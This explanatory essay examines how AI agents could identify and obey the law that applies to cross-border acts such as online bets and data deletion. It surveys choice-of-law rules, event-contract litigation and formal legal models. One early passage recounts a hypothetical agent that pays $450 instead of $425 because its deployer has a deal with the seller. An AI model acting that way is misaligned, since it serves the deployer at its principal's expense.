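# Specifying jurisdictional limits for AI agents when the governing law is contested

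## Jurisdictional limits and contested law

A jurisdictional limit is a constraint on an AI agent's actions whose content depends on which place's law applies. Examples are "place bets only where betting is legal" and "send customer records abroad only if the law allows it." Before anyone can check whether the agent kept to such a limit, someone has to determine which legal system applies. This is usually obvious for a clerk behind a counter, but often not for software that acts over the internet. The person who gives the instruction, the computer that carries it out, the business at the other end and anyone harmed by the result may be in four different countries, or American states with different rules, and the courts may not have decided whose rules apply.

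The idea that AI systems should obey the law has grown into a small research field. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers and computer scientists, treats legal compliance as a lower bound on how such systems should behave. It lists jurisdiction first among the decisions a designer has to make, ahead of which areas of law to include and how to interpret them.

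In this section, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, filing or messaging, with little step-by-step direction. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a language model that drafts a travel itinerary leaves a human to read it and act on it, whereas an agent can change the world directly. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The term comes from agency law, the law governing people who act for others. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into service, and it may differ from the developer that trained the model.

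An agent's principal and its deployer can want different things. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys at $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. A similar conflict could arise over legal limits, where the principal mostly wants the purchase to go through, while the deployer may care more about the countries where it holds licences and bank accounts.

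### State power and choice of law

International lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three separate powers of a state: to make rules, to hear cases and to enforce. These powers differ in reach. States often write rules about conduct abroad that has effects at home, and their courts can sometimes hear a case against a company that has never had a physical presence in the country. But a state's officials cannot act on another state's territory without its consent. A British regulator may therefore have a rule that covers a New York company and a court that will hear the case, but be unable to close the company's New York office.

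A limit such as "obey the law" concerns which countries have the power to make rules. A deployer worried about fines is asking which countries can enforce their rules, which is a different and usually shorter list. Whoever writes the limit needs to decide which of the two they mean.

Choice of law, also called conflict of laws, is the set of rules by which a court that has accepted a case decides which place's law governs the dispute. These rules apply mainly to private disputes, such as a buyer suing a seller over goods that never arrived. Courts routinely apply another country's contract law. They choose one law for each issue, but they apply some of their own rules whichever law they choose.

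In public and criminal law, by contrast, each state decides only whether its own rules cover an act. A Nevada judge does not try people for breaking English gambling law. Because nobody chooses between the states' rules, several can apply to the same online purchase. An agent that had mastered choice of law would know which contract law governs the purchase but might not know whether it was a crime. This is a weakness in the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, which uses established conflict-of-laws principles to find the relevant jurisdiction and includes criminal and constitutional law among the areas an agent could follow. The method suits contracts and torts much better than crimes.

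### Four ways in which law is contested

The law can be unsettled in four ways, so even a designer who had read every statute would sometimes find no answer.

- Valid claims conflict. The European Union's blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and American law threatens penalties for ignoring those sanctions. Each rule is good law in its own system, and no court stands above both.
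- A law's reach is undecided. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, dates from 1986. Until August 2026 no US appeals court had ruled on how such statutes apply to AI agents.
- A law's validity is under challenge. Federal law in the United States displaces state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. A state gambling statute may turn out to have no force against an exchange with a federal licence, and in the meantime it stays on the books and officials go on enforcing it.
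- Sovereignty is in dispute. Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea, so which law applies there depends on whose claim one accepts.

A high court can settle how far a statute reaches or whether it is valid, so a careful agent could try to predict the ruling or wait for it. But a conflict between two valid laws may have no such resolution, since the European company could win every case in Europe and still face penalties in America.

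### Who answers for an agent's acts

Instructing an AI agent to follow the law leaves a gap, because the law puts duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) describes two ways to address this. On the "actual" approach, legislatures would impose duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights. On the "fictive" approach, an agent breaks the law when it does something that would have been illegal for a human to do. O'Keefe prefers actual duties, at least in some cases, partly because agents will increasingly do things no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once, and judges will struggle to imagine a human equivalent.

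The fictive approach is the one available now because it requires no change in the law, but it is difficult to apply to jurisdictional limits. Using it means asking whether a human would have broken the law by doing the same thing, and the answer can depend on where that human is. A person who buys a betting contract is in a particular country. For an AI agent, the imaginary human could be placed in the data centre or with the principal. The approach doesn't specify which, and the two places may have opposite rules.

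Existing law mostly avoids the puzzle by attributing the agent's acts to a person. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. According to *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026), a report from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), Article 5 of the Model Law recognises contracts that automated systems form and perform, and Article 7 links the systems' actions to natural or juridical persons (humans or bodies such as companies). These articles address who is bound, but they leave open where the parties are and which connecting factors (the facts that tie a matter to a place's law) a court should use when the contract names no court and no law. HCCH lists both among the questions that automated contracting raises.

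Attribution also provides some of the deterrence that punishment provides for human agents. A human agent who overspends the principal's budget may have to pay the difference, and one who commits a crime can go to prison. Riedl and Desai note that software faces neither consequence. Only the principal, the deployer or the developer can therefore have a reason to keep the agent within the law.

American courts have begun to decide whether an AI agent's user or the company that makes the agent is the one accessing a computer. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter, and a federal trial court then issued a preliminary injunction because it found that Perplexity was probably accessing Amazon's systems without authorisation. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court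 for the western states, vacated the injunction. The panel held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026).

The reasoning depended on how Comet is built. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots of what the browser shows to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the panel read that word to mean a person, not an AI tool. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, because holding Perplexity liable would have required a novel reading of an anti-hacking law and might have exposed ordinary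 users to prosecution. The panel reached the same result under California's equivalent statute.

The court expressly limited its holding to the record before it and acknowledged that the legal understanding of such agents will change with the technology. The case was about computer access, not gambling, contracts or where an act takes place. Unlike Comet, many agents run the browser in the deployer's data centre, so the deployer's machines do contact the other side. A court could apply the same reasoning to such an agent and rule against the deployer.

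### Candidate locations

If the law attaches to persons, the law that applies to an AI agent could depend on where any of several persons is, and courts might also consider where some of the machines are. Kolt and colleagues give the fullest list of candidates: the location of the agent's operations, its servers, its developer, its deployer, its user, and the people its actions affect or are likely to affect. They do not choose among these, and they also leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose.

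Their technical suggestions are more definite. An agent could draw on live geolocation, on what it knows about the user or deployer, and on agreements that name an applicable law. It could look up rules in a regularly updated database for each jurisdiction, and its developers could write jurisdictional rules into its standing instructions. These measures help an agent apply a test for the relevant place, but the test itself has to come from elsewhere.

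The list should distinguish where the user lives from where the user is now, since "the user's location" can mean either and legal rules use both. It should also list the counterparty separately, such as the shop or exchange on the other side of the deal, because whether the deal is lawful often depends on whether the counterparty holds the right licence.

### The travelling-user example

Later sections use the following case to test different views. A Nevada resident visiting London tells an AI agent to buy a contract on the result of a football match, with the limit that it do so only if the purchase is legal. The agent's browser runs in a data centre in Virginia, and the exchange that sells the contract is in New York and federally regulated.

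Nevada law might apply because her home is there, and English law because her hotel is there. The servers are in Virginia and the counterparty is in New York. The developer and deployer could be in any of these places or elsewhere. The purchase is ordinary and would take the agent perhaps a minute.

In Britain the main statute is the Gambling Act 2005 (Northern Ireland has its own legislation). It defines betting to include bets on the outcome of a race, competition or other event, so a contract on a football result is betting whatever the seller calls it. The exception is a contract that counts as a regulated investment, which falls under financial regulation instead. Since an amendment in 2014, a foreign company with no equipment in Britain needs a licence from the Gambling Commission if people use its service there and the company knows or should know that they do. A company that provides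 the service without a licence commits an offence, but an adult customer who places a bet with it does not.

So British law may permit the traveller to buy something the exchange is not allowed to sell her. Her limit, "only if it is legal", doesn't settle whether the agent must avoid helping anyone commit an offence or must only avoid causing its principal to break the law. The deployer may also need a licence, because the Act requires one for services that facilitate bets between other people, and it is debatable whether a shopping agent is such a service. It is also unclear what the exchange should know when the order comes from a machine in Virginia.

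In the United States, the law on event contracts is openly disputed. An event contract typically pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi, a leading exchange for these contracts, holds a licence as a "designated contract market" from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of its trading volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are swaps, a kind of derivative, and that federal law therefore preempts state gambling law. A company spokeswoman said in NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) that 50 different regulators cannot govern one nationwide exchange. The states reply that these contracts are sports bets.

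Four federal appeals courts have now ruled, and they disagree. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey on 6 April 2026. Porter (2026), the judge who wrote the opinion, found that the company had a reasonable chance of proving preemption. Much depended on how the court defined the regulated field. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win* reproduces the passage in which the majority defined it as trading on federally designated markets, rather than sports gambling as a whole, as New Jersey had argued. Federal control looks exclusive over the narrower field, but it would be surprising if Congress had given a commodities regulator control of all sports betting.

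The other three courts sided with the states. On 28 August the Ninth Circuit held that federal law probably does not preempt Nevada's gambling rules for sports contracts (Levy, 2026, *Federal appeals court panel gives Nevada a win*, Associated Press). Kalshi has said that trading in sports, entertainment and election contracts is blocked in Nevada. *Sixth Circuit Denies Kalshi Rehearing in Ohio, Tennessee Cases* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit ruled that Ohio and Tennessee can enforce their gambling law against the company, and has since refused a rehearing, with no judge asking for a vote. In mid-November a divided Fourth Circuit panel left Maryland free to enforce its law too. *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland* (Tupikova, 2026) notes that the two judges in the majority agreed for different reasons. This complicates the example, because federal courts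 in Virginia, where the traveller's agent runs its browser, follow the Fourth Circuit, and a ruling without shared reasons gives them less guidance.

The Third, Fourth and Ninth Circuit rulings are also only preliminary. The judges were deciding whether to block state enforcement while the cases continue, which involves predicting who will win.

Meanwhile, the federal and state governments are acting on opposite views of the law. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* (2026) reports that by June the CFTC had sued gambling authorities in eight states, including New York. In late October it sued Utah, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, according to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026). The CFTC has also been pressing exchanges to relax their geographic restrictions, according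 to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026). An exchange that does what the CFTC wants may therefore risk state prosecution.

New rules may change the argument. VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026) reports that in October the CFTC excluded casino games and ordinary sportsbook wagers from its definition of a swap and proposed to include sports event contracts in it. Much would then depend on who supervises the seller and whether the trade happens on an organised exchange, and very little on the economic substance of what the customer is doing. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that on 4 December the agency approved a separate final rule on public-interest determinations for event contracts.

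The Supreme Court has not settled the question. On 2 September, New Jersey asked it to take the case. The Court's docket for *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026) lists a supporting brief from Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia, and a deadline of 7 December for Kalshi's response. Kalshi now accepts that the appeals courts are split but wants the justices to wait for the CFTC's new rule, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026), published on 8 December. The example therefore uses the law as of early December 2026, when there was no national answer.

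A Supreme Court ruling might not resolve the traveller's case. According to Dorson (2026), New Jersey asks in its petition whether federal law prevents states from regulating sports bets that "occur within their jurisdictions" when a federally registered market offers them. Even if the states win, someone would still have to decide where this bet occurred, with the buyer in London, her home in Nevada, the browser in Virginia and the exchange in New York.

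## Applying the choice-of-law rules courts use

Courts have long had to decide which place's law governs a cross-border dispute, and they and legislatures have written down much of the method. On one view of jurisdictional limits, an AI agent should follow the same steps as a judge and obey whichever law those steps identify.

If an agent applies the choice-of-law rules that courts use, nobody has to invent a test for the relevant place. Lawmakers have already chosen one for most kinds of private dispute and have had decades to fix the ones that worked badly. The tests mostly depend on where the people, property and harm are, so the agent can often ignore where its servers are. Using the court's method should also lead the agent to obey the law that a court will later use to judge its deployer.

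An agent that can read statutes in many languages might be better than judges at finding out what foreign law says. Courts struggle with this. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), 49% of the stakeholders consulted for a 2021 study reported such difficulties, and some courts seemed to stretch an exception so that they could apply their own law instead. In Malta and Spain, the court applies national law if the party relying on foreign law fails to prove it.

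### The European rules

The main European rules are in two regulations. Rome I (2008) covers contracts. Rome II, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), covers obligations that don't come from a contract, mainly torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. The United Kingdom kept its own versions of both when it left the EU. Under either regulation, a court may have to apply the law of any country in the world, and each American state counts as a separate country.

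The court first classifies the issue, because different issues have different rules. The basic division is between contract and tort, but there are finer ones. In *Forward to the Past*, von Hein points out that Rome II's general tort rule starts with the place of damage, while its rule for defective products ranks that place below the victim's home and the place where the victim acquired the product. So it matters whether an AI agent is a "product". When von Hein wrote, the EU's product liability directive covered only physical goods. A new directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but courts have yet to decide whether Rome II's product rule now covers software too.

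Some issues fall outside the regulations. Rome II excludes defamation and violations of privacy, so if an agent publishes a false accusation, the court has to use national choice-of-law rules. Rome I excludes the question of whether an agent can bind its principal to a third party, which could be the first thing a shop wants to know when an AI agent places an order.

Next, the court looks for the connecting factor. For contracts, Article 3 of Rome I lets the parties choose the law. If they haven't, Article 4 applies the law of the country where the seller of goods or the provider of services habitually resides. For most other contracts, it uses the habitual residence of the party whose performance is characteristic of the contract, usually the one doing more than paying. The court can depart from these default rules if the contract has a manifestly closer connection with another country.

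Under Article 6, if a business trades in a consumer's home country or directs its trade there, that country's law governs their contracts within the scope of that trade. The parties may choose another law, but the consumer keeps any protection that the home country's law doesn't allow a contract to remove. The article doesn't cover services the consumer receives entirely abroad.

For torts, Article 4 of Rome II selects the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the act that caused it took place. If the victim and the person claimed to be liable both habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. Again, an escape clause selects another country's law if the tort is manifestly more closely connected with that country, for example through an existing contract between the two. Von Hein defends the place-of-damage rule as a fair balance because people can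 usually foresee that their acts may do harm abroad, and victims can rely on the standards of the place where they put their bodies or property. Article 14 lets the parties agree on the governing law after the event, and businesses may also agree beforehand if they negotiate freely.

After identifying the governing law, the court checks whether it must set any of that law aside. An overriding mandatory rule is one a country considers so important to its public interests that its courts apply it whatever law would otherwise govern. Under Article 9 of Rome I, a court can apply its own country's overriding rules and may also give effect to those of the country of performance if they make performance unlawful. Article 16 of Rome II allows only the rules of the court's own country. The European Commission had proposed letting courts apply other countries' overriding rules to torts in limited circumstances,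 but the legislature deleted this provision. Under both regulations, a court can also refuse to apply a foreign rule if the result would be manifestly incompatible with its own country's public policy.

Article 17 of Rome II is especially relevant to an agent deciding how to behave. When a court assesses someone's conduct, it takes account, "as a matter of fact" and so far as appropriate, of the rules of safety and conduct in force where and when the event happened. Following the local rules therefore gives a deployer an argument in its defence, but not immunity. The deployer would still have to establish where the event took place, which could be, for example, the agent's data centre or the office where someone configured the agent.

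### The American rules

Each American state has its own choice-of-law rules. The most influential source is the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* (1971), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It mostly gives factors to weigh, while the European regulations mostly give rules with exceptions.

Under section 6, a court follows its own state's statute on choice of law if there is one. Otherwise it considers seven factors:

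- the needs of the interstate and international systems
- the relevant policies of the forum, meaning the place whose court is hearing the case
- the relevant policies of other interested states, and their interests in the particular issue
- the protection of justified expectations
- the basic policies behind the field of law
- certainty, predictability and uniformity of result
- ease in finding and applying the law

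The section gives no weights.

Section 145 applies these factors to torts. For each issue, the court looks for the state with the most significant relationship to the event and the parties. It considers where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centred. Section 188 does the same for contracts. The court considers where the parties negotiated and made the contract, where they are to perform it, where its subject matter is located, and where they live or do business.

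Section 187 lets the parties to a contract choose the law. Their choice always holds on points they could have settled with an express term. On other points, it can fail if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the deal and the parties had no other reasonable basis for choosing it. It can also fail if the chosen state's law violates a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest and whose law would have governed if the parties had not chosen.

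Many American courts also use some form of interest analysis, which the law professor Brainerd Currie developed in the 1950s and 1960s. The court works out the purpose of each state's rule and asks whether applying the rule would serve that purpose. Suppose state A caps damages to protect its own companies, and state B has no cap because it wants its residents fully compensated. If a company from B injures a B resident in A, the cap would not protect any company from A, so only B has an interest in the outcome. Currie called this a false conflict, and the court applies B's law.

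If the company comes from A and the victim from B, both states have an interest in applying their own law, so there is a true conflict. Currie thought judges should not weigh one state's interests against another's, so the court should apply its own state's law. This approach openly makes the outcome of the hardest cases depend on where someone sues.

A replacement for the Second Restatement is well advanced but unfinished. Roosevelt and Jones (2016), in *What a Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws Can Do*, argued that American choice of law had progressed enough to justify a new Restatement. Members of the American Law Institute approved a draft on torts, property and contracts in 2023, subject to an amendment to one section. They approved another on trusts, contracts, agency and business organisations on 18 May 2026, according to the institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026). That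 summer, the institute still listed the Restatement as a current project in *The ALI Reporter* (2026). Lawyers can already cite the approved drafts as the institute's position.

The drafters have argued over whether courts should accept a legislature's statement of how far its statute reaches. If courts did, an agent could look up that statement, which is much easier than working out which jurisdiction has the "most significant relationship" to a dispute.

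### One deletion in two courts

Suppose a Colorado company deploys an agent to clear out unused cloud storage. Because of a faulty access setting, the agent deletes a Munich architecture firm's archive, which is stored on a server in Frankfurt. The firm has no contract with the company. The company's engineers had ignored repeated warnings that the agent was deleting other people's files. Replacing the drawings costs €200,000.

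The firm could sue in Germany. A German court would classify the claim as a tort and apply Rome II. German law would govern because the damage occurred in Germany, the parties aren't based in the same country, and they had no earlier relationship that might trigger the escape clause. Under Article 15 of Rome II, German law would determine both liability and the amount of compensation. It would compensate the firm for its loss but doesn't award punitive damages, so the most the firm could get is about €200,000.

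The firm could also sue in Colorado, whose courts follow the Second Restatement for torts. The judge would consider each issue separately under section 145. German law might well govern whether the company has to compensate the firm, because the injury and the victim are in Germany. But punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so on that issue the judge would give most weight to the place of the conduct and the company's place of business, which are both in Colorado. Colorado allows punitive damages for wilful and wanton conduct, normally up to the amount of the actual loss, so the firm could recover as much as €400,000.

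Here the forum affects only the amount owed, since both courts would treat the deletion as wrongful. In other cases the forum can matter more, even within the EU. Thirteen member states belong to a 1971 Hague convention on traffic accidents, and their courts apply it instead of Rome II. If a German company's AI agent is driving a hired car registered in France and injures a German tourist in Lyon, a German court would apply German law, because both parties are based in Germany. A French court, bound by the convention, would apply French law, because the accident happened in France and the car is registered there.

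Whether an act is lawful can also depend on which court hears the case. If an agent cancels a European company's contract with an Iranian customer to comply with American sanctions, an EU court would apply the EU's blocking statute as an overriding rule of its own, while an American court would apply the sanctions.

### Acting before there is a court

A judge in Munich applies the choice-of-law rules that bind German courts. An agent about to delete an archive doesn't know which court will hear the case, so it doesn't know which rules will determine the governing law. The court depends on where the victim sues, and a well-advised victim compares the laws that the available courts would apply and sues where the result is best. To identify the governing law, the agent therefore has to predict a choice of court that itself depends on which law each court would apply.

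Some of the facts these rules depend on don't exist yet when the agent acts. The agent has to predict where damage will occur, whereas a judge can find this in the record. Under Article 14 of Rome II, the parties could also agree on a different law after the agent has acted.

The European answer is to have every court use the same choice-of-law rules, so that the applicable law doesn't depend on which court hears the case. Von Hein traces this aim to the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, and a recital of Rome II adopts it expressly. The approach mostly works within the EU, with exceptions such as traffic accidents. But an agent whose acts also affect people in Colorado or Singapore can't rely on it.

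Whoever writes the limit could instead name a court, for example "apply the rules that an English court would apply." The agent can then start from that court's choice-of-law rules. But the writer has made the crucial decision about whose rules to use, and a court elsewhere can ignore it.

A more cautious agent could run the method for every court that might plausibly hear a case, and act only if all of them would find the act lawful. This should be enough for most everyday purchases, where the courts would agree. It also works when only one court could plausibly hear the case, for example because the user, the counterparty and the deployer's assets are all in one country. But the agent could not act when the courts would disagree, which is when it most needs guidance.

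### Formal models

Researchers have been translating this method into logic for more than a decade. In *The Modular Logic of Private International Law*, Dung and Sartor (2011) modelled how legal systems divide cases and rules among themselves. They suggested that the model could also govern dealings between agents from differently regulated virtual societies without a central regulator, which is close to what a jurisdictional limit has to do.

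*Logical Models for Private International Law* (Rotolo and Sartor, 2024) represents each legal system as a separate module, with rules on jurisdiction (whether that country's courts can hear the case), competence (which of those courts can hear it) and choice of law. When someone brings a case before a court, the program checks that country's jurisdiction rules and then whether the court is competent. It then uses the choice-of-law rules to find which country's module should supply the answer, and sends the question there.

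Rotolo and Sartor illustrate a conflict with an Italian company that fails to deliver goods to a British one, though it has acted in good faith. The contract chooses American law, and the case is in an Italian court. In simplified form, the two rules are:

- n₁: duty of good faith, good faith, failure to perform ⇒ (Italy) not liable
- n₂: party to the contract, failure to perform ⇒ (US) liable

Both rules fit the facts, and their conclusions contradict each other. The contract's choice of American law gives n₂ priority over n₁, written n₂ > n₁, so the company is liable. Dung and Sartor held that no real conflict remains once choice of law has selected one system. Rotolo and Sartor disagree, because the Italian court still has its own constitution and overriding mandatory rules, which may conflict with the American rule. They suggest that the program could return no conclusion when a constitutional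 rule of the forum applies.

The model handles disputed readings of the law well. Suppose one reading of a statute makes a party who breaks a contract always liable, and another makes that party liable only if at fault. A "sceptical" program would conclude nothing. Dung and Sartor prefer "credulous" reasoning, in which the program derives both outcomes and labels each with the reading behind it. This is better for a lawyer advising a client, because a court will eventually adopt one of the readings. It also gives an agent an accurate picture of the disagreement, but the agent still has to decide whether to act.

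Choice-of-law rules can also send a question back and forth between legal systems. In *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*, Markovich writes an ordinary legal rule as a pair (a, x), meaning that in situation a, x ought to be the case. A choice-of-law rule is a pair (A, N), which assigns a whole class of cases A to a whole national legal system N. But N includes its own choice-of-law rules, which can refer the case to another system. Markovich gives the true story of a Hungarian who moved to France, became a French citizen and died, leaving a house in Hungary. Hungarian rules selected French law because he was a French citizen, while French rules selected Hungarian law because the house was in Hungary.

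If courts followed the two sets of rules literally, the rules would refer to each other forever. The Hungarian statute stopped the loop by providing that Hungarian law applies whenever the foreign law refers back to it, which lawyers call *renvoi*. Rome II avoids the problem by ignoring the foreign country's choice-of-law rules. Markovich notes that Dung and Sartor's model leaves out renvoi, and asks what would have happened if the man's partner had started the proceedings in France.

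*Legal Knowledge Representation in the domain of Private International Law* (Contissa and Sartor, 2020) describes a working program that encodes the core of Rome I, Rome II and the EU's regulation on jurisdiction in Prolog, a logic programming language. Legal experts helped, and often had to choose one of several possible interpretations of a rule. The program treats an exception as inapplicable unless it can prove otherwise. This is convenient for advising on a dispute whose facts are known, but it would be dangerous in an agent, because the agent would disregard any exception it didn't know about. The program can reduce the danger by prompting the user for missing facts.

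Calegari, Contissa and colleagues built a working version of the modular model in *Arg-tuProlog*. In their test case, a defendant named Marius lives in Rome and has his place of business in Sofia. The program finds that courts in both cities have jurisdiction and flags the inconsistency, but doesn't resolve it. A program for finding the governing law can therefore fail to determine which court should decide what that law is.

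None of these systems can handle much of the open-ended part of the method. A program can store the rule "apply the law of the country where the damage occurs", but applying "manifestly closer connection" or section 6's seven unweighted factors takes judgment. Rotolo and Sartor hope future research can model such judgments by comparing a new case to precedents factor by factor, or by scoring how far each outcome promotes certain values. Better software wouldn't remove the more basic difficulty that the modular model starts with a case already before a particular court.

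### Old problems and new ones

Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, argues that AI adds little new to the field. He lists six problems that the internet already posed and that AI poses in much the same form: finding a connecting factor, claims that spill over into other countries, overlapping claims, gaps where no country's law applies, poor cooperation between states, and the unclear role of intermediaries. He gives the example of an Italian company that trains an AI model on servers in the United States and Singapore with staff in India and Nigeria. He writes that only a lawyer would think the training has one location, but lawyers have faced the same difficulty in locating online defamation for years.

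He seems right about that, but he also says that lawyers have made "remarkably little progress" on finding connecting factors online. An agent that borrows their method will face the same unsolved problems. It also has to apply the method before it acts, whereas courts work out where an online defamation happened after someone has published it.

The HCCH report of January 2026 lists as unresolved how existing choice-of-law instruments apply to AI disputes, what happens to automated contracts when countries regulate AI differently, and how far mandatory consumer rules limit the parties' choice of law. HCCH staff plan to keep monitoring characterisation (classifying the legal issue), jurisdiction, connecting factors and public policy, among other topics. These cover nearly every step of the choice-of-law method. The HCCH is not preparing a treaty on these issues, and it gives higher priority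 to central bank digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens.

Choice-of-law rules written specially for AI could be worse than the existing ones. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation on AI liability with its own choice-of-law provisions. Its strict liability rules for high-risk systems would apply where a system caused harm on EU territory. Von Hein objects that the proposal dropped nearly every refinement in Rome II, including the rule for parties who live in the same country, the escape clause and the freedom to choose the law. He compares it to American doctrine of the 1930s. It would also leave some cases to Rome II, such as damage in Basel, Switzerland, caused by a high-risk system operated across the border in Freiburg, Germany.

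His criticism supports using the existing rules, at least for compensation after an accident, and the EU has not replaced them. In *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, Cappiello (2026) finds that EU legislation on AI largely fails to address which law applies, and warns of uneven enforcement as a result.

The Law Commission of England and Wales has gone further and questioned whether there must always be one governing law. Its *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law* covers assets such as crypto-tokens, whose ownership records may sit on computers all over the world with nobody in charge. For wholly decentralised systems of this kind, the commission provisionally proposed in 2025 that courts stop looking for a single applicable law. Courts would instead aim for a just outcome, considering factors such as the parties' legitimate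 expectations and perhaps the terms of the software protocol they had joined. Lehmann (2025), in *Digital Assets and PIL*, calls the proposal groundbreaking.

By contrast, a known company deploys most AI agents, a known person instructs them, and the machines they run on have owners, so there are enough connecting factors, and usually too many. The proposal would also be of little use as a limit, because an agent can't check in advance whether a judge will find the outcome just.

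Svantesson proposed in *A Vision for the Future of Private International Law and the Internet* (2019) that AI should identify every rule, from any country, that applies to an activity and then reconcile those rules. He calls these rules together the activity's "contextual legal system". An email from Canada to China about someone in Romania would have a system made up mainly of those three countries' laws, while the system for a social media post to friends in 100 countries would be enormous.

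The system would assess each rule separately. A country might have good reason to apply its consumer law to a foreign seller, less reason to apply its company law, and none to apply its marriage law to the seller's employees. For each rule, the system would consider whether the country has a substantial connection to the matter and a legitimate interest, and whether applying the rule is reasonable given everyone else's interests.

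This avoids one weakness of ordinary choice of law, since it can cover criminal and regulatory rules as well as private ones and doesn't have to pick a single country. AI may become very good at the research needed to find all the rules. Reconciling them is harder, because if an agent decides that Nevada's interest is outweighed and ignores a Nevada statute, Nevada's prosecutors don't have to agree. Svantesson wrote in 2019 that the necessary technology already existed, but in his later article he says that "we are very far away" from anything of the kind.

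### The travelling user

For the Nevada resident in London, the method answers part of the question fairly clearly. An English court would use the UK's version of Rome I and would first have to classify the event contract. If it is a financial instrument traded on an organised market, the law governing that market applies and the consumer rule does not. If it is a bet, the court would apply Nevada law under the consumer rule, but only if the exchange does this kind of business in Nevada or directs it there. An exchange that blocks sports trading in Nevada, as Kalshi does, probably does neither. In that case, the court would apply the law named in the exchange's terms or, if they name none, the law of the exchange's home. Unless the terms name another law, the court would probably apply New York law whether the contract is a financial instrument or a bet.

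A Nevada court would probably also honour a New York choice-of-law clause. Under section 187 of the Second Restatement, it would do so unless applying New York law violated a fundamental policy of a state with a materially greater interest. Nevada has a strong policy on gambling, but its interest is weaker when the customer is in London.

So New York law, including the federal law in force there, most likely governs the contract and would determine whether the exchange has to pay her if her team wins. But choice-of-law rules don't select among the gambling and financial regulations that decide whether she may buy the contract, and even within New York, federal preemption is still disputed. An agent told to buy "only if it is legal" would still have no basis for going ahead.

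## Following the law of every place targeted or affected

An AI agent could obey the law of every place whose people it targets or affects, instead of working out which law a court would select. This would cover the criminal and regulatory rules that choice of law leaves out, and several countries' laws could apply to the same act.

The case for this view starts with the people the agent affects. The Munich architects who lost their archive live under German law, vote for the legislators who write it and rely on it in running their business. They had no say in where the agent ran, and probably no way to find out. It would be odd if their protection depended on whether a stranger had rented computers in Frankfurt or Virginia.

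A rule based on the machine's location would also let deployers pick their own law. In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), the American publisher Dow Jones asked the High Court of Australia for a rule like this. It wanted to answer only to the law of the place where it kept its web servers, unless that place was "merely adventitious or opportunistic". Four judges replied jointly that the rule would obviously suit the publisher, and that people would argue about the exception, such as whether it is opportunistic to put servers in a country because they are cheap to run there. The problem is worse with AI agents, because a cloud provider can move the work between data centres without the user noticing.

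Courts and legislatures have used three tests to decide whether a place has a close enough connection to something done online. An accessibility test requires only that people there can reach the material. An effects test requires that harm occur there. A targeting test requires that someone directed the activity at people there. Many of the leading cases concern whether a court may hear a claim. Whose law applies is a separate question, but the same connection often settles both.

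### Accessibility

In October 2000 Dow Jones's *Barron's Online* published an article that Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, said defamed him. The editors worked in New York and the servers were in New Jersey, but Gutnick sued in Victoria. The High Court let the case go ahead there under Victorian law because defamation harms a reputation when someone reads and understands the words, and subscribers had downloaded the article in Victoria.

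Dow Jones's lawyer warned that publishers could face libel suits in about 190 countries, a few of them with "utterly barbaric" laws, according to PBS (2002). The judges answered that publishers must be able to predict which laws apply to them, but that "certainty does not necessarily mean singularity". They added that publishers can nearly always identify the relevant defamation law from the person the article is about.

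*Gutnick* is narrower than a pure accessibility decision, though people often cite it as one. Gutnick had a reputation in Victoria to lose, and he claimed only for the harm there. The European Union comes closer to a pure accessibility test. Treppoz (2026) explains in *Deepfakes and Private International Law* that someone whose personality rights suffer online can sue in any member state where the content is accessible, but that court can compensate only for the damage in its own country. To recover for all the damage, the victim must sue where the publisher is established or where the victim has their "centre of interests", which is usually where they live.

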